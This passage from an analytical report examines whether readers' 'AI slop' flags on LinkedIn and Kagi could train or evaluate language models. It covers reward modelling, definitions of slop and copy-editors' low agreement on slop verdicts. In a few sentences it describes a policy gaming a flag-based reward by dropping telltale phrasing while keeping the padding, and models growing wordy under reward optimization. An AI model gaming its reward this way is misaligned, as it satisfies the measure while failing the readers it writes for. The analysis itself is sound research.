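# Crowd flags of low-effort AI text as a feedback signal for training models

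## How readers' flags could reach a model's training

"AI slop" is a popular name for text, pictures and video that look machine-made and careless. In writing, it usually means padded, generic or careless prose that the reader presumes to be AI-generated, though people disagree about which of these faults it requires. Some websites now let readers report slop through a button, a tag or a comment, and each such report is a slop flag. A website can collect millions of flags at very little cost. Developers of language models already train their systems on people's judgments of text, which are slow and expensive to collect. Flags might therefore supply some of these judgments, either to teach a model to write less slop or to measure how much it writes.

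### LinkedIn's button

LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button on 30 July 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, 2026). It had reason to add it, because the detection firm Pangram had estimated that AI wrote 41% of the long posts LinkedIn members published from April to June (cited in Tubefilter, *40% of LinkedIn posts are AI slop*, 2026).

A member flags a post by opening the three-dot menu at the top and choosing "Seems like AI slop". LinkedIn then shows a short thank-you message and hides the post, according to The Next Web's *LinkedIn now has a 'Seems like AI slop' button*. The member will probably see less from the same author afterward, but the post keeps its reach among other members unless many of them report it. Sam Corrao Clannon, who leads LinkedIn's products for creators, told Social Media Today that the option is not for reporting violations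 of the site's rules, and that members who use AI to polish their language are doing nothing wrong. Authors who draw many reports get a private notice on the statistics page for their posts. In remarks quoted by Tubefilter, LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said the company uses the notice because AI and slop are different things, and because authors should hear from human readers rather than rely on a detector that may be wrong.

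Srinivasan said that slop is "hard to define and the definition changes", and that the reports also let LinkedIn tune its models. He meant classifiers, programs that here separate slop from other posts. SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting ‘AI slop’ after previously encouraging it* (2026) reports that the button is one of several signals that inform them. LinkedIn has not disclosed how much weight a report carries. Engadget's *LinkedIn says its AI slop button is working* calls the company "cagey" on the point, though Srinivasan mentioned safeguards against members who use reports to target one another.

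LinkedIn had a classifier for slop before it gave members a button to flag it. In the spring of 2026, its editors and content managers labelled thousands of posts as generic or original. They worked from detailed definitions, and several people usually reviewed each post, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*. By October, the company had a team, largely former journalists and social media specialists, who helped train its model on what a useful post looks like, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *LinkedIn Fights AI Slop, Now 40% of Its Long-Form Posts* (2026). Members' flags therefore add to labels that experts made much more carefully, since members have only four words on a menu to guide them. But members can flag posts on a much larger scale, and their flags could help LinkedIn notice when readers' complaints change.

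In August Srinivasan published the first results. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* that more than a million people clicked the button in its first two weeks. Engadget reports a million *uses*, which is a weaker claim because a small group of users could have produced all those clicks. Even if a million people did click the button, they were only about one in 1,300 of LinkedIn's more than 1.3 billion registered users.

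The other result was that members' views of "what we classify as AI slop" had fallen 40% in a few weeks. Engadget took this as a sign that the button was having some effect. It may have helped, but nobody outside the company can separate its effect from that of changes to LinkedIn's detection systems. Srinivasan credited both the reports and the detection changes, as TechSpot notes, while the CNN report credits better detection alone.

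A more basic problem is that the 40% drop does not show whether the flags are accurate. It counts views of posts that LinkedIn's own classifier has marked as slop, and LinkedIn limits how far those posts spread. Suppose the classifier marks 1,000 posts, 400 of which are thoughtful pieces by people who write stiffly. If LinkedIn cuts the reach of all 1,000 and views of "classified slop" drop by 40%, they would have dropped by the same amount had every post been junk. Changing the classifier midway makes the figure even harder to interpret, because the posts that count as slop in August are then not the kind that counted in July. To find out whether the flags are accurate, LinkedIn would have to give careful readers a sample of flagged and unflagged posts without telling them which were which, and neither the million clicks nor the 40% comes from such a comparison.

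An earlier LinkedIn figure has a similar gap. The company said that in tests before the button existed, its system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time. The Next Web pointed out that LinkedIn shared no data on false positives, which are good posts that the system marks as generic. Without that data, readers can't tell how many of the system's marks are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 posts are generic, a system that catches 94 of them and also marks one in ten of the other 900 will produce 184 marks, and 90 of them will be wrong.

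### Kagi's review of each report

The search engine Kagi also collects slop reports, but it reviews each one individually before taking any action. Kagi announced the scheme in *Introducing SlopStop* (2025) and describes the procedure on its help page, *SlopStop*. A user who finds a suspicious page, image or video in the search results clicks a shield icon to report it. Kagi usually reviews the report within a week, and the user can check whether it is still under review or has been judged "AI slop" or "Not AI slop". Several reports about one website speed up the review but don't determine its outcome.

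For web pages, the outcome depends on the whole site. If the page is AI-generated but the site is mixed, Kagi labels the page and doesn't change its ranking. If the site is mostly AI-generated, typically above 80% of its pages, Kagi labels it as slop and moves it down the results. Anyone who disagrees can file a "not AI slop" report, which starts a new review.

A user's flag on Kagi serves as a tip, and Kagi's reviewers decide the label. Their review protects the data from careless and malicious reports, but it adds a delay and requires staff. The reviewers check whether a machine made the page and how much of the site is machine-made. They don't check whether the page is padded or dull, so a dull page written by a person would presumably be labeled "Not AI slop". This test is sensible for a search engine fighting content farms, but it is the wrong one for a developer who wants a model to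 write better, because even a model's good answers are AI-generated.

### How human judgments train a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text by running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The resulting model can continue any passage, but it has no particular tendency to do so helpfully, because the most likely continuation of a question on the internet may be another question or a bad answer. Developers then use human judgments to train it to respond more helpfully.

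Raters usually judge answers by comparing them. A rater reads a prompt, such as a request to explain how vaccines work, and two answers to it, then picks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair. Developers like comparisons because people are bad at giving absolute scores. One rater may give an answer six out of ten and another may give it eight, even if they agree on which of two answers is better.

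Next the developer has to turn a heap of comparisons into scores. The standard tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a single number attached to it, a score *r*, and that the scores fix how often raters will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

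If the two scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Raters needn't be unanimous, because the formula allows for the weaker answer to win sometimes, and more often when the scores are close.

A reward model is a program that learns to supply these scores for answers that no rater has seen. It is normally a language model itself, altered to output one number instead of text. In training, the developer has it score both answers in a preference pair, then uses the two scores to calculate the probability of the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the rater chose A but the reward model gives A one point and B two, the probability of the rater's choice is 27% and the penalty is 1.31. If the scores were reversed, the penalty would be 0.31. Over many thousands of pairs,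 the developer adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total penalty, and its scores come to match the raters' choices.

The language model that the developer actually wants to improve is known as the policy. It writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers generally add a brake, a deduction that grows as the policy's output drifts away from that of the model they started with. In symbols, the policy maximizes the average of

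r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the policy's probability of giving that answer, π₀ the starting model's probability of giving it, and β the strength of the brake. The brake is there because the reward model is only an imitation of the raters, and its imitation is worst on text unlike any they judged. There are also methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy on the preference pairs directly; the same formula for pairwise choices lies underneath the best known of them.

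The policy learns to earn a high score, so any quirk in the scores, including one introduced by slop flags, ends up in its writing. Verbosity bias is the standard example. Raters and reward models tend to favour longer answers more than the added content justifies, and models trained on their judgments grow wordy.

The other feature is that the formula uses only the *difference* between the scores, so adding ten points to both answers leaves every probability the same. A preference pair can therefore record that one answer is better than another, but not that both are bad. A rater given two padded, empty explanations of vaccines still has to pick one. A slop flag can record the missing complaint because it applies to a single text and means that a reader judged it not worth posting. This is the best reason for thinking that flags might add something to the data developers already have.

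Flags don't fit directly into the training procedure because they come without a prompt or a second answer. A click carries some information, but the absence of one carries very little, because readers may have liked the post, disliked it and scrolled on, or never seen it.

### Four uses of a flag

"Using flags to improve AI writing" can refer to several practices, and they differ in how much damage a wrong flag does.

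The mildest use of readers' flags is ranking a feed, which LinkedIn already does. A flag hardly has to be accurate if it changes only what the member who clicked sees. Someone tired of posts about leadership lessons will be happier with fewer of them, even if people wrote every one sincerely. Accuracy starts to matter when LinkedIn uses the clicks to decide what other members see. A wrong flag can then reduce an author's readership, though LinkedIn can restore a post's reach once it notices the mistake.

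A developer could also use flags to filter training data by training a classifier on flagged and unflagged texts, running it over the text collected for training, and discarding whatever resembles the flagged texts. Kagi plans something fairly close to this. It wants to assemble the largest dataset of AI slop domains on the web, which would be easy to use as a filter, although Kagi announced it as material for building a detector. Random mistakes would do little harm, since a developer with a hundred million documents could lose five million decent ones with little effect. Mistakes concentrated on one sort of writer would be more serious, because the model would no longer learn that style.

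Flags could also be used to evaluate models. Two models could answer the same 1,000 prompts, and readers could flag the answers that seem low-effort. If readers flagged 12% of one model's answers and 9% of the other's, the three-point gap would be a little over twice its standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it. That would be some reason to think the second model draws fewer complaints. Stray clicks that fall equally on both models would make the difference harder to detect without reversing it. A prejudice shared by readers, such as a dislike of bullet points, could reverse it if one model uses more of them. Researchers have begun to develop more careful measures. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) draws up a set of dimensions of slop from interviews with experts in language processing, writing and philosophy, and proposes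 the result as a framework for evaluating AI text. Its annotators marked the particular passages at fault according to a scheme, whereas readers clicking a button have no scheme to follow.

The most ambitious use is to make flags part of the reward. The developer trains a model to predict the chance *s* that a reader would flag a given answer, and subtracts it from the ordinary score:

total reward = r − λ · s

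λ sets how much the predicted chance of a flag lowers an answer's score. Suppose one explanation of vaccines scores 2.0 and has a 60% chance of a flag, while a plainer one scores 1.7 and has a 10% chance. With λ at 1, the totals are 1.4 and 1.6, so the plainer answer scores higher. Over millions of answers, training moves the policy towards writing that readers are less likely to flag.

Using flags as a reward differs from the other uses because the policy changes in response to them. A feed or a filter is affected only by whatever errors the flags happen to contain. In training, the policy produces many answers, and the procedure reinforces those that score well, including those that score well because of an error. LinkedIn has already reduced the reach of posts that use the "it's not X, it's Y" construction. If readers' flags mostly tracked that construction, a policy could drive its predicted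 flag rate close to zero by dropping it and keeping all the padding.

Technically, what LinkedIn and Kagi are doing is close to a reward of this kind, since a slop classifier and a reward model both take in a text and output a number. But the models that the two companies describe sort posts and web pages that someone else has written. Neither company describes using its reports to train a model that writes. Training a writing model on public slop flags is a proposal, and the case for it has to rest on what is known about flags, readers and training of this general kind.

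### The argument for the proposal

Someone who wants to put slop flags into the reward is committed, knowingly or not, to the following premises.

1. **One meaning.** Readers who click the button are reporting the same property of a text. If some mean "a machine wrote this" and others mean "this is empty", their flags do not add up to a measure of anything.
2. **Agreement.** Different readers, shown the same text, mostly agree on whether it has that property.
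3. **Judgment of the text itself.** Readers respond to the words on the page, and would give the same verdict whoever they believed the author to be.
4. **Representative flaggers.** The people who flag have roughly the same standards as the people who will read the model's answers. A million clickers out of 1.3 billion registered users might, or might not.
5. **Resistance to gaming.** People who want to hurt an author, or to get their own machine-made text past the readers, cannot shift the flags very far.
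6. **New information.** Flags carry something that preference pairs lack. Otherwise a developer could save the trouble and collect more pairs.
7. **Improvement under optimization.** When a policy learns to draw fewer flags, its writing gets better, and does not merely lose the features that readers have learned to look for.

If all seven are true, a developer who trains a model to avoid slop flags will end up with a model that writes better.

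## What a slop flag asserts

A LinkedIn member who clicks "Seems like AI slop" on a post may mean that the post is poor, that its author made little effort, or that a machine wrote it. Any one of these claims about quality, effort and provenance can be true while the other two are false. The proposal's first premise, that a flag has one meaning, therefore depends on which claim members have in mind.

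### Quality, effort and provenance

The claim about quality is true if the post serves its readers badly. It may repeat itself, get facts wrong, or use 600 words where 60 would do. A reader can see much of this in the text, although catching an error may take outside knowledge. Readers also differ, and a beginner may learn from a post that bores an expert. Judging quality can also take time, and someone who flags a post after two lines is guessing about the rest. Hargadon (2026) describes slop as writing that draws readers in with polished sentences and only later turns out not to make sense.

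Effort depends on what the author did before posting, such as how long they worked and whether they checked anything, and the text doesn't record this. The quality of a post doesn't reveal it either, since a bad post may have taken a weekend and an expert can write a good one in five minutes. Hargadon adds that "sloppy" implies the author could have done better and didn't bother, so a reader would also need to know what the author was capable of. Low effort also isn't always a fault. MINT Research's *AI Slop*, a review of definitions of the term, points out that people usually think efficiency is good.

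Readers do know how much effort a text demanded of *them*. Furze argues in *The Effort Economy of Slop* that a writer's revisions normally spare the reader work, and that generative AI reverses this, because the writer does almost nothing while the reader has to check for invented facts and work out whether anyone understood the subject. A reader can honestly report that a post was hard work to read, but that is a complaint about the text, and the author may still have worked hard on it.

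The claim about provenance is true if a language model produced the words. This is clear when a model or a person wrote the whole text, but many authors edit a model's draft or have a model edit theirs, and MINT Research treats these mixed cases as a spectrum. Readers can only infer provenance from clues such as stock phrases, and a person can write any sentence that a model can. Shaib and colleagues note that some people who know AI writing well can recognize it reliably, but people can flag text without having that skill.

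The words "seems like" suggest a more modest reading, in which the member reports only an impression. Every sincere flag is then true, but much less useful, because a developer who trains on flags has to assume that the impression is good evidence of something else.

### Published definitions

Three dictionaries disagree about whether slop must be made with AI and whether it must be low in quality, and none of their definitions mentions effort. Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its 2025 word of the year, defines it as low-quality digital content that people make with AI, usually in bulk (Fortune, 2025). That definition requires both low quality and AI, but not bulk production. Cambridge's definition covers online content of "very low quality, especially when it is created by artificial intelligence", so slop can also be written by people. Oxford's definition, which Shaib and colleagues adopt,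 covers material made with a large language model that is "often viewed as being low-quality or inaccurate". Read literally, it requires that a model made the material, but only that people often consider it poor.

The programmer Simon Willison, who helped popularize the word in 2024, was more concerned with how the text reaches its reader. MINT Research quotes his description of slop as content "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". By that standard, a chatbot's answer to its user is never slop, however bad it is, because the user asked for it. Using the word for a model's answers means dropping this condition.

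Academic writers have tried looser definitions. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, think that no formal boundary will ever separate slop from everything else. They offer three properties that most AI slop shares, in the way that members of a family share features without all having the same nose:

- **Superficial competence.** The text looks skilled but lacks substance, craft or anything its author wanted to communicate.
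- **Asymmetric effort.** Producing it took far less work than it would have taken without AI.
- **Mass producibility.** It suits a system that produces and distributes content to a mass audience.

The list combines quality, effort and scale, and assumes the content is AI-generated. Belshaw, in *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, doubts that any of the three properties describes the AI content most people meet. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, object that the main example Kommers and colleagues give doesn't fit. They imagine a child who has AI make a video of their father dancing in his underwear. The video is meant for one viewer, so it doesn't flood anyone's feed, and the child is making a definite joke, so it doesn't lack communicative intent.

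Kommers and colleagues partly answer this by allowing for personalized content as long as it *could* be mass-produced. But almost anything a model writes could be, so the property excludes very little, and the point about the joke stands. A family resemblance can tolerate an example that lacks one feature, but it doesn't provide the rule that someone labelling texts needs for how many features may be missing.

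MINT Research proposes defining slop as fluent but shallow content that a model wrote or helped to write, produced cheaply at scale and distributed through channels built for engagement. It treats whether such content is objectionable as a separate question, which depends on whether the content predictably makes it harder for people to find and trust good information. This definition is clearer than the dictionary entries, but a reader looking at one post can check only whether the writing is fluent but shallow.

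Ordinary users apply the word more loosely than any of these definitions allow. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums. They classed 305 as concerning defects in the content, including 35 that objected to its origin. For these 35, content could be slop simply because no human had made it. Some users spoke of "human slop", and others used the word for something they liked. One praised an example as "high-quality AI Slop", which contradicts Merriam-Webster's definition.

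The study shows that people use the phrase "AI slop" to mean different things, but it can't show how common each meaning is among people who flag text. Most of the discussion was about images and video, where the giveaways include melted faces and merged bodies. Li and Banks also searched for the phrase "AI slop", so most of the users presumably took machine origin for granted and had no need to complain about it separately.

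### What the two platforms count

LinkedIn's internal definition is mostly about quality. Corrao Clannon described slop to Social Media Today as content that is "potentially sophisticated or polished in its presentation, but lacks substance", with no particular experience, perspective or insight. The definition also concerns effort, since it covers empty text posted to attract attention without any work by the author. In May 2026 another LinkedIn executive, Laura Lorenzetti, had made all three claims, describing slop as low-effort, AI-generated and lacking a real perspective or substance beneath its polish, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *It's ok to use AI to help you write*.

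The notice that LinkedIn planned for authors changes the emphasis again. According to Srinivasan's announcement, reproduced in Storytelling Edge's *LinkedIn declares war on Slop with "Seems like AI Slop" button*, it would tell authors when members felt a post "may have come off as inauthentic or heavy use of AI". An author who receives it learns that members had doubts about how the post was written or whether it was sincere, but not whether it was too long.

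Press accounts differed on what the button was for. Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as a way to flag posts that users believe are low-quality *or* overreliant on AI, while a later article in Fortune (2026) described it as a way to flag posts that appear to be AI-generated. A member who had read only the later article would have good reason to flag an excellent post that seemed AI-generated.

Kagi's stated aims are also broader than its test. Kagi promised action against "deceptive" AI-generated content in its announcement, and on its help page it describes the target as low-quality and mass-generated. But its reviewers judge web pages by origin alone, and Kagi lowers the ranking of any image or video it finds to be AI-generated, regardless of quality. A flag that Kagi's reviewers uphold therefore labels something different from a flag that LinkedIn's editors would agree with, and a developer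 who pooled them would be mixing two different datasets.

### Five hard cases

The table applies one dictionary definition and the two platforms' criteria to cases in which quality, effort and provenance come apart.

| Text | Merriam-Webster | LinkedIn's internal definition | Kagi's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded press release written by a person | No | Yes | No |
| Excellent explanation written by AI | No | No | Yes, on a mostly AI site |
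| Careful human post polished by AI | No | No | Unclear |
| Correct but templated answer | Only if AI wrote it and the template makes it poor | Yes, read literally | Depends on who wrote it |
| One good text posted a thousand times | No | No | Depends on who wrote it |

The press release takes 800 words to announce that a company has moved offices. No machine was involved, and a committee may have worked on it for days, so it can't be called low-effort. People have long complained about such writing. According to Scientific American, Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary gave "grubstreet", after a London district of hack writers, as a name for any "mean production". The critic Francesco D'Isa, whose argument MINT Research discusses, concludes that mediocrity has always been normal and that people now hold machines to a different standard. MINT Research replies that Grub Street publishers had to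 pay for paper and typesetting, whereas an extra page of AI text costs almost nothing. That is a good reason to worry more about AI text in bulk, but it doesn't improve the press release. A developer who wants a model to write well should train it on a flag on this text, even though the flag is wrong about the author.

Anand's *Is all AI content slop?* describes a real example of the second case, an essay that the AI model Claude wrote in the style of Malcolm Gladwell to explain a paper. Anand read every word, found it more accessible than the paper, and asked whether it was slop. It took little effort and a machine wrote it, so it has two of the three properties listed by Kommers and colleagues. If it really is a good explanation, its competence isn't superficial, so it lacks the third. A reader who flags it because a machine wrote it is right about its origin, but a reward based on that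 flag would teach a model to avoid good explanations.

The third case might be a nurse who writes up twenty years of observations about shift changes and has a model tidy the English. LinkedIn allows this if the post represents the author's own voice and perspectives, according to a statement from Lorenzetti quoted in PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote*. But TechRadar reports that LinkedIn also targets signs of AI composition, including the "em dash problem", and a model may well add those signs when it polishes a post. Readers can see the dashes, but only the details in the post can convince them that it draws on twenty years of observations.

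Whether a templated answer is slop depends on its purpose. A numbered list works well for explaining how to reset a router but is irritating in a condolence letter. LinkedIn's criterion of personal experience or perspective doesn't suit router instructions, which need neither. It was made for a site where people speak as themselves. Storytelling Edge suggests that readers mind AI writing mainly when they expect another person's voice, and much less when they want something objective. If a developer applied LinkedIn's standard to a chatbot, the model might invent anecdotes, since it has no personal experience to draw on.

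In the last case, nothing is wrong with the text. A reader who sees one copy likes it, but a reader who sees thirty copies flags it. Platforms do penalise repetition itself. According to PYMNTS, YouTube won't pay for repetitive, mass-produced videos, and in January it removed 16 major channels from its revenue-sharing programme. But a reward model that scores one text at a time has no access to the number of copies, so it would have to predict the flags from the wording alone.

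### Whether the word is too vague to measure

One response to these cases is not to measure slop at all. Mantzarlis (2025), in *A tentative taxonomy of AI slop*, fears that the term will change as "fake news" did, from a name for knowingly false headlines posted for profit to an insult for journalism that a politician disliked. MINT Research raises the related problem that the word identifies a kind of content, condemns it and implies a remedy all at once. If the term is an insult with no defined boundary, there may be no fact that makes a flag correct or incorrect. A classifier trained on such flags would learn a mix of complaints, and that mix would change with fashion.

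This argument proves too much, because a concept can lack a sharp boundary and still be measurable. Li and Banks call slop a *fuzzy set*, a category to which things belong by degrees, and degrees are often measurable. Baldness has no sharp boundary either, but we can count hairs. Teachers mark essays for "quality" by scoring the argument, evidence and organization separately, so two teachers who disagree about the total can find out where they differ. Shaib and colleagues similarly break slop in text into components such as repetition, relevance and factual accuracy, which annotators can mark one by one.

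The reply is sound for quality, but it doesn't apply to LinkedIn's single button. Measuring a vague term through its components requires asking readers about each component, and the button records only that they flagged the post. Suppose 100 readers flag one post for padding, while another post gets 60 flags for sounding like a machine, 30 for padding and 10 from people who have seen it too often. Both posts have 100 flags. A short menu of reasons would distinguish them, but it would get fewer clicks. Readers still couldn't see effort or provenance in the text, so the menu would only sort their guesses about those.

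### The claim each use needs

A flag that changes only one member's feed doesn't need to be accurate about effort, quality or provenance. Effort matters mainly when deciding what an author deserves, for example on a platform that pays its creators. Model developers use flags to judge either quality or provenance, and the two can call for opposite decisions about the same text.

A developer who wants to keep AI text out of training data needs flags that correctly identify whether AI wrote a text. One reason to filter it out is a finding by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), recounted by MINT Research, that models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose the rarer elements of their data and end up producing nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that keeping real data alongside the synthetic text avoids this collapse, so the need for a filter is less pressing than the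 first finding suggests. Unlike a quality filter, this one would have to discard an excellent explanation written by AI and keep a padded press release written by a person.

A reward for better writing needs flags to be right about quality, since a model wrote every answer that the reward will score.

Flags that mix the two claims can rank a padded answer above a better one. Suppose 10% of readers would flag a padded answer as empty and another 5% would flag it as machine-made. A concise, accurate answer uses bullet points and a stock phrase, so 2% would flag it as empty and another 20% as machine-made. If the two answers otherwise score the same, subtracting their total flag rates of 15% and 22% puts the padded one ahead, even though five times as many readers would flag it as empty.

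## How far readers agree about slop

The proposal's second premise is that readers who see the same text mostly agree on whether it is slop. If they don't, their flags are a weak signal, even if every flag means that the reader found the writing poor. Shaib and colleagues tested something close to this premise by asking professional copy-editors to judge the same texts under the same definition. The copy-editors agreed on the overall verdict about as often as they would by chance.

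### Nineteen definitions and seven codes

Shaib and colleagues first surveyed 19 people: six in language processing, five in writing, three in machine learning, two each in engineering and linguistics, and one in philosophy. All but one had at least three years' experience in their field, and 14 used language models more than twice a week. Only 11 had come across the word "slop" in connection with AI. The researchers asked them to define it and list its characteristics in their own words, then sorted the answers into recurring features, which they called codes.

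The experts clearly didn't start with a shared definition of slop. Irrelevance came up most often, in nine of their 19 answers. Seven people mentioned factual errors, seven repetition, six poor coherence and five a low density of information. These counts probably understate how much the experts agreed, because people answering an open question leave out things they would accept if somebody suggested them.

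After a trial run, the researchers merged the features into seven codes:

- **Density.** The text uses many words to convey little.
- **Relevance.** It doesn't address the question or serve its purpose. Someone asks how to run a faster marathon and reads that running is good for the heart.
- **Factuality.** It makes false, invented or misleading claims.
- **Bias.** It is one-sided, or it has no point of view where it needs one.
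- **Structure.** It repeats itself or follows a formula.
- **Coherence.** Its ideas don't connect, and following it takes effort.
- **Tone.** Its voice doesn't suit the occasion. This code also covers wordiness, unnatural phrasing and needlessly difficult vocabulary.

The researchers told the copy-editors that a text isn't slop just because they recognize it as AI-written, and that people can write slop too. This removes much of the confusion between how good a text is and who or what wrote it, which affects a public flag button, so any remaining disagreement should mostly be about the writing.

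### The copy-editors and their texts

Five copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years of professional experience, tested the codes on ten news articles and ten short answers, then met to discuss their results. Most of their disagreements were about what the terms meant, such as whether "fluency" meant correct grammar or natural language, and about whether to mark every fault or only the worst. Three of the five took part in the main study.

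The news articles came from an earlier study of how well people recognize AI text. Some were human articles from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. Language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro) wrote others from the same headlines, sometimes with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. The articles averaged 871 words and took 10 to 15 minutes each. Models also wrote the short answers, which averaged 55 words, in response to real Bing queries.

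Each of the three editors read the whole text, labeled it slop or not slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and gave each passage one or more codes. Each editor covered 71 articles and 41 answers. The agreement results come from the 45 articles and ten answers that all three covered.

### What the editors marked in slop

Shaib and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of a slop verdict changed with the faults an editor marked. Across all the texts, each of the seven codes made a slop verdict more likely, and relevance, density and tone had the largest effects.

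In news articles, the codes that predicted slop were relevance, density, tone, coherence and bias, while in the short answers they were factuality and structure. This difference is reasonable, since a 55-word answer has little room for padding and its reader mainly wants the right fact. It also means that flags collected in one setting may not work well in another. LinkedIn posts resemble the articles more than the answers, so a model trained on flags from posts could learn a good deal about tone and little about accuracy.

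The editors also marked more passages in the texts they called slop. The correlation between the number of marks and the verdict was 0.70 for news and 0.51 for short answers. Part of this correlation comes from the instructions, which were to highlight passages after answering "yes". Editors could also highlight passages in texts they did not call slop, but they had less reason to.

Pooling the three editors' verdicts also hides how differently they judged. When the researchers fitted the formula to each editor separately, density, relevance, factuality and bias predicted the first editor's verdicts. Only density predicted the second editor's, and no code reliably predicted the third's. Two editors can accept every definition in the guide and still reach opposite verdicts if one cares most about errors and the other about padding.

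### Agreement on the verdict

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts on which two raters give the same verdict. It can mislead, because raters who never look at the texts will also agree sometimes. Two people who each say "not slop" to 90% of texts at random will agree on 82% of them. Statisticians therefore correct for chance:

score = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1, and chance-level agreement scores 0.

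Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both use this formula and differ only in how they estimate p_e. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, set out both versions for two raters and a yes/no label. If the raters say "yes" to shares p₁ and p₂ of the texts, and π is the average of the two shares, then

kappa: p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

AC1: p_e = 2π(1 − π)

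Kappa defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if raters kept their own rates of "yes" but assigned their answers at random. AC1 assumes that raters guess on only some of the texts. It treats a guess as a coin toss, which produces agreement half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of texts on which at least one rater guesses. That share can't be observed, so the statistician Kilem Gwet approximated it as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. The approximation is highest when the answers split evenly and falls towards zero when nearly all of them are the same.

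The table gives both scores for each pair of editors. Raw agreement is calculated from these scores, assuming that each editor called 36% of the texts slop, which was roughly the average.

| Editors | Kappa, all texts | AC1, all texts | Implied raw agreement | Kappa, news only | AC1, news only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.12 | 0.07 | about 49% | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.11 | 0.21 | about 58% | 0.29 | 0.42 |
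| 2 and 3 | 0.01 | 0.16 | about 54% | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The three kappas for all texts average zero. The best result, 0.29 between editors 1 and 3 on news, counts as "fair" on Landis and Koch's widely used scale. On that scale, scores above zero and up to 0.20 are "slight", and anything lower is "poor".

### Whether rarity explains the low scores

Shaib and colleagues caution that the kappa scores look poor because the editors rarely chose the slop label. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes this effect, which appears when observed agreement and chance agreement are both high, because the correction for chance then leaves very little room for a good score.

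In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists checked whether individual points in human-written peer reviews were correct. Pairs of scientists agreed on 84.7% of the points, but kappa was only 0.12, while AC1 was 0.81. The scientists judged nearly all the points correct, so chance alone would have given them about 83% agreement. Similarly, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of labels with fewer than 14% positives, in which raters agreed more than 85% of the time but had chance-corrected agreement below 0.45.

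In the slop study, Editors 1 and 2 had a kappa of 0.37 and an AC1 of 0.94 for the density code. Those figures fit a count in which both editors marked one of the 55 texts for low density, only one editor marked each of three others, and neither marked the remaining 51. On that count, they agreed on 52 texts, which is much more agreement than a kappa of 0.37 suggests.

The slop verdict is different, because 36% is not rare. If two editors each say "slop" 36% of the time, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is

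0.36² + 0.64² = 0.13 + 0.41 = 0.54

A kappa of 0.01 means that editors 2 and 3 agreed on about 54% of the texts. AC1 is consistent with that figure. It estimates chance agreement at 2 × 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.46, so raw agreement of 54% gives a score of about 0.15, close to the 0.16 that the researchers report. By both measures, the editors agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. If they had called half the texts slop and still agreed on 54%, kappa would have been about 0.09. The imbalance in their verdicts therefore lowers kappa by less than a tenth of a point, and the scores are low mainly because the editors disagreed.

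AC1 is higher here only because its formula attributes less agreement to chance. Two raters who independently called a random 36% of texts "slop" would have an AC1 of about 0.15. The score of 0.16 is barely above that, and the 0.07 for editors 1 and 2 is below it. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values can't be compared, and that Landis and Koch's labels are inappropriate for AC1. So the AC1 of 0.42 on news can't be called "moderate" agreement, as a kappa of 0.42 would be.

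AC1 has serious defenders. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, describes kappa's statistical problems as well documented, and the peer-review example shows why someone might want an alternative. But AC1 could be badly misleading on a public website, where flag rates are far below 36%. If two readers each flag a random 1% of posts, they agree on 98% of posts, almost always because neither flagged them. Their AC1 is 0.98, but their kappa is zero. A platform could truthfully report an AC1 of 0.98 even though its readers hardly ever flagged the same post.

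### What three editors can establish

With only 55 shared texts, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.15. The true figure for a pair that scored 0.11 could plausibly be zero or 0.4. The study can't distinguish weak agreement from none, but strong agreement is very unlikely for these editors and texts.

All three editors were native English speakers from North America, and the models that wrote the texts date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may leave fewer obvious faults for editors to agree about. The news sample may also have been unusually hard, since it consisted of professional journalism and imitations of it. Social feeds contain plenty of blatant junk, and readers would presumably agree about that more often. But LinkedIn members might agree less often than the editors did, because they flag posts from a menu, without the written guide, worked examples and several rounds of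 discussion that the editors had.

Breaking slop into its components improved agreement only a little. On the news articles, kappa ranged from −0.11 for tone to 0.23 for factuality. Factuality probably did best because editors can look up facts such as whether a quoted scientist exists. Experienced editors also agreed little about density (0.16), even though padding is the complaint most closely associated with slop.

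### Agreement on the faulty passages

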